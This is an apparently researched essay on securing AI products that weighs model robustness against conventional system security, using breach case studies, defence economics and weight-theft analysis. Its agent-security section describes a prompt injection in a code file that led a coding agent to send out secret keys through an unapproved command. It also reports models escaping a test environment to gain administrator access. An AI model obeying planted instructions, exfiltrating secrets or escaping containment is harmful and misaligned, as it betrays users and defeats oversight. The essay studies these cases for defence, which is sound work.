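The retailer could install something similar, a monitor that cuts off anyone who downloads customer records in bulk and fails 20 per cent of the time. If it watches the database itself, it covers all three routes, and the yearly chance of a breach falls from 34.8 to 7.0 per cent. If it watches only the assistant and the staff logins, the chance is still 31.0 per cent, because the administration page isn't monitored. The saying is a good guide unless the routes share a barrier that can still work when the lock fails. An alarm doesn't add this protection if a burglar can disable both it and an electronic lock by cutting the power.

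### What it costs to defend every route

Colonel Blotto games, which mathematicians have studied since 1921, quantify the disadvantage of having to defend several routes. Two sides divide limited resources among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys many versions, including one in which the defender has to win every contest (a weakest-link objective) and the attacker needs to win only one (a best-shot objective).

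If the defender has budget X, the attacker has budget Y and there are n contests, the defender succeeds with probability

- X/(2nY) if X is less than nY;
- 1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY.

With n contests, the defender does exactly as well as it would in the ordinary game against an attacker with n times the money. If budgets are equal, its chance of winning is 50 per cent with one contest and 10 per cent with five. To have a 90 per cent chance over five contests, the defender must outspend the attacker 25 to 1. Closing one of the five reduces this to 20 to 1. This is a reason to remove any route the retailer can do without, for example by deleting the administration page.

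The defender does best by spending the same amount on every contest, drawing that amount at random so that the attacker can't predict it, while the attacker does best by putting everything into one contest chosen at random. These results assume that the higher spender always wins, that neither side sees the other's plan, and that each side has to keep to its budget only on average.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, describe earlier work by Clark and Konrad in which spending more improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The attacker's best plan in that model is to attack every target. People in a laboratory experiment followed the theory only partly. When the higher spender was sure to win, attackers went for a single target more than 80 per cent of the time. When spending only improved the odds, they still went for a single target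 in almost 45 per cent of cases, and attacked every target less than 30 per cent of the time.

Kovenock and Roberson's own model comes closer to the retailer's position because it combines routes and layers. Some of its networks are "best-shot", which means they hold as long as the defender wins at least one target in them. A route with several layers is one such network. The attacker wins by taking any one network, so the routes together still form a weakest link. In every equilibrium, the attacker goes after at most one network, and if that network is best-shot, attacks every target in it.

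### Five harms and the place of the model in each

Schneier advises drawing a separate tree for each goal an attacker might have. The table does this roughly for five harms, including one with no attacker. A "link" here is the defence on one of several alternative routes.

| Harm | Routes | Layers on the route through the model | Model robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | Exposed database, stolen password, flawed web page, supplier, assistant that can read records | Resistance to manipulation, limits on which records the assistant can read, alarm on bulk downloads | A link; irrelevant if the model cannot reach the data |
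| Theft of weights | Break-in, stolen credentials, dishonest employee, supplier | Usually none, since the thief does not need the model's cooperation | Irrelevant, unless the model itself may attack the servers |
| Dangerous help to an authorised user | This model or another one | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, account bans | A layer, often the decisive one; a link if other models offer the same help |
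| Takeover of an agent | Web pages, documents, tool results, messages from other agents | Resistance to hidden instructions, tool permissions, human approval | A layer; the only one if a permitted action does the harm |
| Harmful output in ordinary use | No attacker, so no routes to choose between | Training for accuracy and care, output filter, human check | Irrelevant in the strict sense; the model's everyday behaviour is decisive |

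The risk to customer data depends largely on what the retailer has connected to the assistant. An assistant that can look up only the signed-in customer's orders adds little risk to other customers' records, but one that can search the whole database could be the weakest route to that data.

Model weights are files on a server, and a thief can copy them without interacting with the model, so training the model usually does not protect them. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's own models escaped their test environment and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's response included tighter control over access to model weights. At a laboratory with models this capable, the models' own conduct can also put the weights at risk, so training them to stay within bounds protects the weights too.

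When a user seeks dangerous help from a model, they have a valid account and pass every login check, so server security does not prevent the harm. The remaining defenses are mostly model-level safeguards, plus the power to ban the account. The strongest reason to doubt the value of these defenses is that the user can turn to another model. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites a count by the security vendor ThreatDown of more than 6,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose labels advertise a lack of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. If one of them can give the same help, the user still has another route after a careful provider refuses. But download counts do not measure what these models can do. If a leading model can help with something that the others cannot, its safeguards may be the only thing stopping the user.

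People disagree most about the model's role when the harm is agent takeover. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) answers the objection that robustness should come first by arguing that even a perfectly aligned model breaches security if it mistakes text in a document for a command from its user. Alignment covers cases where the agent recognises a goal as harmful, and authorisation checks cover those where it does not, so neither can replace the other.

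*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which two layers failed in turn. An instruction hidden in a code file told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them out. The model failed first, by complying. The approval rules failed next. Many commands that could send data to unknown addresses needed human approval, but `ping`, a network test, did not, so the agent could use it to send out the keys as part of the address it looked up. Either a more resistant model or a stricter list of commands would have stopped this attack. Where several agents pass messages to one another, each is also a possible way in, so one weak agent can expose the whole system, even though each agent's robustness is still a layer of defense.

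In ordinary use, nobody is trying to make the model misbehave, so resistance to attack doesn't prevent the harm. The assistant that calls a recalled heater safe needs better training or a better check on its answers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes models' false statements and flattery from its scope, so its case for controls outside the model does not extend to this harm. A later check also can't always correct an earlier fault. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that guardrails on an agent's actions can't fully neutralise bad information taken in at the start. A filter that compares answers with an outdated recall list, for example, will pass the wrong answer about the heater.

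The same safeguard can therefore greatly reduce one harm and do little or nothing about another. Under the figures above, if the retailer halved the rate at which people succeed in manipulating its assistant, successful refund fraud would fall from 2 to 1 per cent of attempts, but the yearly chance of losing the customer records would fall only from 34.8 to 34.2 per cent. Deleting the administration page instead would cut the chance of losing the records from 34.8 to 6.9 per cent but do nothing about refund fraud or dangerous answers.

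No single rule covers a whole deployment, so the retailer has to work out what a measure does in each tree and add up the losses it would prevent. An attack missing from the trees adds nothing to this sum, as if it posed no risk. To find such gaps, Schneier suggests giving the finished tree to someone else and asking what it leaves out.

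## Breaches of AI products through conventional flaws

The retailer's old administration page is invented, but many AI companies have left something like it open. Their breaches are the main evidence for spending on system security before model robustness. The argument for that order has three premises:

1. Attackers take the cheapest route that gets them what they want.
2. In many AI products, the cheapest route is a conventional flaw, such as a database with no password.
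3. Closing that flaw avoids more loss per dollar than making the model more robust.

If all of this is true of a product, its owner should spend the next dollar on the system. But any of the premises can be false while the others are true. A fraudster's easiest route may be to lie politely to the assistant. A flaw in the system may be the easiest way in but expensive to fix, for example when half of a company's software depends on the same outdated component.

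### How attackers choose a route

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, written in 2022 by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, gave a slogan to the idea that attackers prefer easy methods. A gradient shows how a model's output would shift if each part of its input changed slightly. Someone with full access to a model can use gradients to search for an input that the model misjudges. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group, drawn from industry and universities, could not identify a real attacker who had done this.

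The group also examined 100 web pages that had got past a phishing classifier and might have been altered to do so. According to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the phishers had used simple tricks such as cropping images, masking parts of them and stretching a company's logo. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about programs that use machine learning to detect network intruders. Outsiders can't see such a program's gradients, and it isn't designed to take their queries, so blind changes to the traffic are more practical. The lack of known cases is limited evidence, though, because defenders rarely get to examine an attack they failed to notice.

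This is good evidence that attackers prefer methods that take little effort, but not that they avoid attacking the model. The phishers attacked a model using ordinary image editing. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that real attackers "prompt engineer" instead of computing gradients, trying different wordings until one works. This also attacks the model, and it can be very cheap. Timm and colleagues put the cost of a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at about $58.

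Decoy servers have recorded attackers going around the model. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026), describes a small group of these servers with fake cloud credentials in the files where careless developers keep real ones. Over six days, six machines rented from Google's cloud took 53 sets of credentials. Within ten seconds of each theft, someone tried the credentials on Amazon's service for running AI models and requested the cheapest model. The attacker's script also looked for files that might hold OpenAI or Anthropic keys, and it posed as the web crawlers of several AI companies to avoid notice.

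This attacker wanted to use a model at someone else's expense and planned to do it without a jailbreak or prompt injection. The decoys show that attackers exploit leaked keys quickly and automatically, but not how often they choose that over manipulating a model, because a decoy web server catches only people who look for files. It would have missed anyone who spent the same six days talking a chatbot into refunds.

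### Microsoft's tests of its own products

Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. These included standalone models, which customers reach at a cloud address, and systems built on models, such as copilots (assistants inside other software), plugins and other applications. The team worked mainly on application security at first. It later spent more of its time on harmful content but kept testing for data theft and leaked credentials.

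Its clearest example of a conventional flaw is an AI application that processed video. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component, that allowed server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on the outsider's behalf. Without involving the model, the testers scanned the services behind the application, wrote and uploaded a malicious playlist file, and checked the replies for details of internal resources they had no right to see. The product's engineers fixed the problem without changing the model, by updating FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment with no network access.

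In the paper's second example, which comes from outside Microsoft, Weiss and colleagues found that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of the pieces in which they were sent. Here too, only sending the data more securely could help.

Other operations combined both kinds of weakness. In one, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to take users' private data. A more resistant model might have stopped the attack early, and tighter limits on what the script could do might also have stopped it.

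The study reports the share of operations that looked for safety or security problems, but not the share that found a conventional flaw. Only one of its five case studies, the video application, involves a weakness outside the model. The other four concern a picture that carries forbidden instructions, an automated scam, a chatbot's replies to people in distress and gender bias in generated images. The team chose these cases to illustrate its lessons, so the ratio doesn't show how common conventional flaws are. All the products also came from one large company, whose own security staff probably remove many of the simpler flaws before the red team arrives.

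The study reports the judgement of people who have tried both kinds of attack many times. They recommend starting with simple techniques and attacks on whole systems, because real adversaries are more likely to attempt those. They also say that a team that tests only models will miss important flaws, and that testers should look for both old and new weaknesses.

### Databases, passwords and storage left open

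Breaches at AI companies are more direct evidence of which flaws exist in products people use. The useful facts about each breach are what the flaw was, what data it exposed, whether outsiders took the data, and whether a more robust model would have made any difference.

In an early case, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 because a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The company traced the bug to an open-source library that fetched information from a cache, a store of recently used data. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the library could send the reply to someone else. OpenAI reported that the bug might also have revealed payment details, such as email addresses and the last four digits of cards, for 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour period. Users who saw other people's data had not gone looking for it. Even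 perfect refusal training would not have prevented the leak, because the fault was in the library and not the model.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had left a database open to anyone on the internet without a password, a flaw that had nothing to do with the quality of its models. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and an intruder could have taken full control of it. Wiz thought others had probably found it too, because it was so easy to find, but had no proof.

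McDonald's screened job applicants with a chatbot called Olivia, supplied by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to its administration site with the user name "123456" and the password "123456". They could then read other applicants' details by changing a number in a request, the same flaw as in the retailer's order page described in the first section. The system held about 64 million applicant records. Paradox.ai said that nobody except the two researchers had used the account. According to *Wired*, Carroll and Curry had first tried prompt injection on the chatbot, without success. This is a rare case in which the same people tried both kinds of attack, and the conventional one took less effort.

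Chat & Ask AI, an app that offers several companies' models, kept its data in Firebase, a Google service that stores data for mobile apps. 404 Media reported that a researcher called Harry could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, including questions about suicide. Firebase let almost anyone register as an "authenticated" user, and the app's settings gave such users access to the stored files. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) calls this a well-known and documented mistake. It is hard to establish whether anyone copied the data before Harry found it. He then wrote a tool to look for the same mistake and found it in 103 of the 200 iOS apps he tested, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*.

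In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported an even larger collection of exposed files at 302.ai, which also passes users' requests on to other companies' models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) summarises Cybernews's findings. A storage area that 302.ai rented from Microsoft was open to the public and held 17.6 million files. Most of the volume was images, video and audio, but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. Some logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex-doll manufacturer, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had taken anything. Because the fault lay in 302.ai's storage, the models' developers could not have prevented it.

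Similar mistakes have exposed user data at several companies that sell AI products. Bitdefender's *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records* reports that the company left the files in an open storage area. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (2025) reports that an unsecured server at Vyro AI leaked 116 gigabytes of user activity logs, including the tokens that keep people signed in. Anyone with a Gmail account could read over 50,000 chats between children and a toy made by Bondu, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* reports that a researcher could access 13 million conversations with household robots.

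Apps written by AI can also have conventional flaws. Lovable builds apps from written descriptions, often with a database from the company Supabase. The app's creator has to set rules for who may read each row of the database. In 2025 Matt Palmer, an engineer at the competing company Replit, scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found that 170 of them had missing or inadequate rules. A model that wrote better rules, or warned that there were none, would have prevented many of these flaws. Making the model harder to manipulate would not have helped, since nobody had manipulated it.

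### Exposure and theft

Most of these cases are exposures, meaning outsiders could have taken the data. Researchers found the flaw, and often nobody knows whether anyone else found it first. An owner that reports "no evidence" of theft may have checked complete access records, or may have kept none.

Canary tokens are fake credentials or web links that raise an alert when someone uses them, which makes theft easier to detect. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the security company Dragos planted them in about two million prompts and sent these to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt had its own links and keys, so an alert showed which prompt somebody had read.

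The tokens revealed thefts at three companies that run models for others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the earliest theft dated from mid-July and that none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Within hours, they tried some of the keys in those requests and used them to search for more credentials. The same servers were handling real customers' requests, and Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied those too.

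Some of the stolen requests used a setting called zero data retention, under which the provider promises not to keep prompts after answering them. Moore, who led the research, said this "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The setting limits what the provider stores, but an intruder on the server can copy prompts as they arrive. A jailbreak-proof model would not have protected the prompts either.

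NEAR AI also runs models for customers. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models, to execute code on one server. From there the intruder reached a system behind a retired chat product and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an old installation outside NEAR AI's protected environment. While on the server, the intruder could have watched customers' requests being processed, even those in confidential mode.

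Together AI, another hosting company, blamed its own coding agent for a leak of customers' prompts, according to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*. The company had kept samples of the prompts in a private store for testing. While working on one of the company's public projects, the agent published a credential that opened the store. An outsider then downloaded the samples, including five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. As with Lovable, a more careful model could have prevented the leak, but so might a program that checks code for secrets before publication, probably at lower cost. In the same month, Fireworks AI disclosed its second breach, which exposed some chats from the note-taking service Notion, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*.

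| Case | Flaw | Did outsiders take data? | Would a more robust model have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Fault in a caching library | Other users saw some by accident | No |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Database without a password | Not known | No |
| McDonald's hiring chatbot, 2025 | Trivial password, no check on record numbers | Only the researchers, according to the supplier | No |
| Lovable apps, 2025 | Missing database rules | Not known | No, but a model that wrote safer code would have |
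| Chat & Ask AI, 2026 | Wrong database settings | Not known, apart from the researcher's sample | No |
| 302.ai, 2026 | Public storage area | No evidence of it | No |
| NEAR AI, 2026 | Flaw in the software that runs models | Yes | No |
| Together AI, 2026 | Published credential | Yes | No, but a more careful coding agent would have |

Confirmed thefts are fewer and much smaller than exposures. NEAR AI lost the details of about 100 people, while Chat & Ask AI left the messages of 25 million users exposed. Thieves may have overlooked the large databases, or thefts may have gone unnoticed because nobody had put canary tokens in them. Headline figures give the amount of data an attacker could have taken, so an estimate of expected loss also needs the probability that someone takes it.

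### What it costs to close a flaw

Companies often fix flaws like these quickly once they know about them. DeepSeek closed its database within an hour of hearing from Wiz. Codeway, the developer of Chat & Ask AI, reportedly corrected the settings in all its apps within hours. WotNot, however, took more than two months and needed several reminders. It explained that it had changed the storage settings for a particular purpose and then failed to check who could get in; the fix was probably small once someone noticed it was needed.

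These repair times make system security look cheaper than it is, because they start only after an outsider has found the flaw and reported it for free. An owner who hasn't received such a report must pay to search every database, password and component, including the many that have no flaws. The owner's main concern is how likely the search is to find something.

The two scans imply very different returns on a security review. Suppose the retailer can have someone review its database settings for $2,000. Suppose also that, if the settings are wrong, there is a 10 per cent chance that a thief will notice within a year, at a cost of $200,000. If flaws are as common as in Harry's scan, where 51.5 per cent of apps had one, the review avoids an expected loss of 0.515 × 0.10 × $200,000, or $10,300, which is about $5 for every dollar spent. If they are as common as in Palmer's scan, where the share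 was 10.3 per cent, the review avoids an expected loss of only $2,060 and barely pays for itself.

The retailer's robustness work in the first section returned $2.70 per dollar, so the review is the better purchase only if more than 27 per cent of comparable apps have the flaw. All these figures are invented except those from the two scans, but the comparison shows where the argument for system security can fail. Robustness would have prevented none of the loss in most of the breaches above, so any effective repair beats it for that harm. But the retailer faces other harms, and robustness may be worth more against those than a search of databases that are probably closed already.

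The retailer also has to repeat the check after each change. WotNot's storage became public through a later change of settings, and an update can reintroduce a flaw that an earlier one fixed. Repeating the check should take less effort than the first review if a program can do it, and programs are good at scanning for open databases. There is no equally simple test of whether a model will resist a newly worded attack.

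Deleting data can take less work than defending it. NEAR AI's intruder got account details through a retired product and chat histories from an old installation. Together's prompts were samples left over from testing. If the retailer deleted its chat logs after a month, a thief would find less by any route, whether through the administration page or by talking the assistant into reading out old conversations. But staff could no longer look up old complaints, and fraud investigators would have less evidence.

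Security work can also create new exposures. After Dragos published its findings, the Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had been copying web links from some customers' requests and automatically opening some of them. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news digest, reports that the affected requests included some with zero data retention. MiniMax switched the mechanism off for the requests concerned and deleted the recorded links. It said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties, but a private link can itself be a secret.

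### What the published cases leave out

A list of breaches shows that conventional flaws are real and sometimes damaging, but it can't show what share of all AI incidents they cause, because it includes only incidents that became public and that someone chose to count.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and explains why it includes each one. It includes the Bondu toy case because an AI system powered the toy's conversations and produced the transcripts. The fault lay in an unsecured website rather than the AI, and the same flaw would not qualify if the toy had played recorded stories. Under a rule like this, conventional flaws will make up a growing share of "AI incidents" because more products contain a chatbot. To show how often each cause is responsible, a collection would have to record separately whether the model's behaviour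 contributed.

Scans like Harry's and Palmer's avoid part of this problem because they include how many apps were checked as well as how many failed. But each looked for one kind of flaw, and neither tested whether the apps' chatbots would give away data to someone who asked cleverly, so the scans can't show which weakness was more common.

Breaches are also more likely to be disclosed than misuse. Privacy laws in many countries require companies to report a breach of personal data, and researchers can find an open database without the owner's help. When someone gets a model to write a scam letter, the user has no reason to report it, the victim may never know that an AI was involved, and the provider detects it only if its monitoring works. Suppose that 60 per cent of breaches become public but only 3 per cent of cases of successful misuse do. If the public hears of nine breaches for every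 case of misuse, there were actually 15 breaches for about every 33 cases of misuse, so misuse was about twice as common despite appearing much rarer.

Breaches also go unreported. The three hosting companies in the Dragos study didn't know about theirs and might never have found out. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, and its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that after the study it dropped three of them and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 services. The report also lists providers' public statements and notes that some affected providers have made none. Misuse is probably even more undercounted, because using a stolen key can expose the thief, while a jailbreak leaves no such trace outside the provider's own logs.

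Counting cases also treats them as equally serious. The 17.6 million files at 302.ai count as one incident, as would a single conversation in which a model helped someone make a weapon. Nobody is known to have suffered from the first, while the second could kill people. Model failures are not always more serious, since a leaked chat about suicide can ruin a life and a jailbreak may produce only mildly offensive text. But an owner who ranked models and the systems around them by number of incidents would ignore severity, which is half of the expected-loss calculation.

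Large developers have made similar mistakes to these companies, most of which are small. A toy start-up may have no security staff, so its open website is limited evidence about security at OpenAI or Google. But Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had shared a link that exposed 38 terabytes of data, including passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. Antipov (2026), in *Криптокошельки, коммерческая тайна и интимные разговоры*, reported in July 2026 that conversations with Anthropic's Claude had also appeared in search results.

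How much these breaches should guide spending depends on the size of the company. A small deployer can't retrain the model it rents. Its databases and passwords are among the few things it controls, and the published breaches are a good guide to what goes wrong there. A developer of leading models can make a model more robust, which benefits every product built on it. Besides chats and passwords, it could also lose the model weights and control over who gets dangerous help. None of the breaches above involved either, so a developer can learn from them to check its storage settings, but they are little help in deciding how much to spend on robustness.

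## Protecting model weights, and what theft does to other safeguards

A company can change a leaked password or close an open database, but it can't take back stolen model weights. For a developer of leading models, weight theft may be the worst failure of system security, because a single theft also defeats other safeguards that were working.

### What a thief escapes

Most safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers, monitoring and account bans, work only on servers the developer controls, so they don't restrict a thief who runs a copy of the model elsewhere. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, lists three claims that can support a case for safety against malicious users: they can't get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will stop them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. After a theft, the claims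 about monitoring and access are false.

Refusals last a little longer after a theft than safeguards that run outside the model, because refusal training changes the weights themselves, but further training can remove the refusals. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a similar policy for that company's most capable models, gives as a reason for guarding weights that a leak may let someone remove every safeguard, whether trained into the model or run alongside it.

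An outside test in late 2026 gives some idea of how much protection can depend on safeguards that run on the servers, separately from the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so ordinary users would not have noticed a difference. But someone who stole the early version could have got answers on this subject without retraining it. SecureBio also tested an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards in the model or around it. Testers use such variants to find out what a model can do, but a thief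 could presumably use one too.

Some safeguards built into the model might still work after a theft. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes filtering the training data and "unlearning", both of which aim to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to withhold it. A thief would then have to put the knowledge back. How hard that is depends on how thoroughly it was removed and how easily the thief can find the missing material. In principle, these safeguards reduce the harm from both stolen copies and misuse by customers.

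### When theft dominates the risk

Let q be the probability that someone steals the weights within a year, and H the expected harm in a year when that happens. Let r be residual misuse, the harm that people still cause through the interface when nobody has stolen the model. The developer's expected harm for the year is

qH + (1 − q)r.

Here are two invented developers, with harm in millions of dollars.

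| | Good filters, exposed weights | Weak filters, guarded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft, q | 10% | 1% |
| Harm from a stolen model, H | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residual misuse, r | 5 | 200 |
| Expected harm | 104.5 | 208 |
| Expected harm after halving r | 102.3 | 109 |
| Expected harm after halving q | 54.8 | 204 |

Each developer would gain little from improving its stronger safeguard, which is filtering for the developer with exposed weights and weight security for the one with weak filters. Halving the theft probability q saves q(H − r)/2 and halving r saves (1 − q)r/2, so halving q saves more whenever qH is greater than r. With H at $1,000 million, this is true when q is above 0.5 per cent for the developer with good filters and above 20 per cent for the other.

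Refusal rates can improve a lot in practice. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If residual misuse fell in proportion to the requests that get through, r would drop by about four-fifths. The developer with weak filters would then save $157 million of its $208 million, while the developer with exposed weights would save less than $4 million of its $104.5 million.

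Before a model's release, outsiders can't misuse it through the interface, so r is close to zero and nearly all of the risk from outsiders is qH. OpenAI's and Google's policies reflect this. OpenAI requires security controls while a highly capable model is in development, but doesn't require safeguards against misuse to be in place until outside release. Google likewise exempts internal use from its misuse safeguards but still requires security for the weights.

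The formula treats q and r as independent, but they may not be. People who can no longer jailbreak a model have more reason to steal it. If the developer with exposed weights halved r, and the resulting shift towards theft raised q from 10 to just 10.3 per cent, expected harm would rise from $104.5 million to $105.2 million. The formula also covers only one year. A 10 per cent yearly chance of theft comes to 27 per cent over three years, and a thief who steals a copy in the first year still has it in the third. But an old model does less additional harm once better ones are available, including models that anyone can download.

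### RAND's security levels

The founding study on weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, begins with running unauthorised code, for instance through a flaw that already has a patch, and with using compromised credentials. Other categories cover suppliers, physical access to the machines, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. Many of these methods would work equally well for stealing customer records, so protecting weights is largely ordinary security against stronger opponents.

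The study estimates how feasible each vector is for different kinds of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the study. The five security levels correspond to five kinds of attacker.

| Level | Attacker the level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
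| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Moving up a level therefore removes a type of thief rather than a fixed percentage of q, and the benefit depends on what that thief would have done. Suppose the 10 per cent chance of theft in the example consists of 2 per cent for a criminal gang, which would sell the model widely and cause $3,000 million of harm, and 8 per cent for a state, which would keep it and cause $500 million. A level that stops the gang but not the state removes only a fifth of the probability of theft but three-fifths of the expected harm from it. If the state would use the model to build something far more dangerous, most of the expected harm could easily come from the state instead.

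Nobody has shown that a developer can reach the highest security level and still work at a normal pace. SecurityWeek reported in June 2024 that the study expressed doubt that current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is the first version of a standard for the highest level. It assumes attackers have state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

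Weights are easy to locate, which helps the defender. Technical know-how, by contrast, is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a short conversation, as RAND points out in its later study. A developer can keep weights in a few well-guarded places, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

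### How far developers have come

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how, in May 2025, the company introduced stronger protection for weights and stronger safeguards against misuse together, starting with Claude Opus 4. It calls this combination ASL-3. But the current version of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), records that a revision the same month removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the ASL-3 security standard had to cover.

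Anthropic's reasoning in effect claims that qH is small compared with r. Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft was. Few employees could steal the model, so it thought they didn't change the risk much. But one insider who published the weights could supply any number of users, so the small number of potential thieves is reassuring only if each is very unlikely to try.

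OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists enhanced weight protections and encryption among the new controls, and says the company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold. The company was rebuilding its research environment so that one compromised program could not by itself reach the internet or other internal networks, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

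Protecting weights at SL4 or SL5 requires controls that slow down a developer's own researchers every day, so a unit of system effort may well take more resources than a unit of model effort. Google repeatedly gives "costs to innovation" as a reason for not recommending higher security levels. The argument that system security takes fewer resources is based on quick repairs like DeepSeek's, and it doesn't apply to weights.

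Outsiders can't easily tell what this spending has achieved. Google publishes the minimum security levels it recommends and adds that its actual security may often exceed them, but that statement doesn't measure its actual security. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk notes that laboratories' security levels are not public and gives only a personal estimate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from April 2025, says OpenAI's security level can't be judged from the general principles in its policy, and also finds too little accountability. OpenAI does promise regular third-party audits with public summaries.

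Independent work has concentrated on the interface and the model's behaviour. SecureBio tested refusals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside organisations will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but it does not list weight security as a subject. As a result, a developer can support a claim about resistance to misuse with a refusal rate or the price of a jailbreak, but can support a claim about weight security with little more than a list of controls. This could draw money towards preventing misuse through the interface simply because progress there is visible.

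### Two standards at one threshold

All three companies' policies set capability thresholds. When a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place. Most thresholds require both a security standard, which protects the weights, and a deployment standard, which covers how people and the model itself may use its abilities.

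| Threshold | Security standard | Deployment standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security controls | Classifiers, access controls for exempted users, continual testing for jailbreaks |
| Google: severe misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Level 2+ | Safeguards that bring remaining risk to an acceptable level, with a written safety case |
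| Google: AI research speeds up substantially | Level 3 | As above, and also for high-risk internal use |
| Google: AI can fully automate AI research | Level 4 | As above, and also for high-risk internal use |
| OpenAI: "High" capability in biology and chemistry | "High" security controls | "High" safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI: "High" capability in cyberattacks | "High" security controls | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use |
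| OpenAI: "High" capability in self-improvement | "High" security controls | None specific to this threshold |

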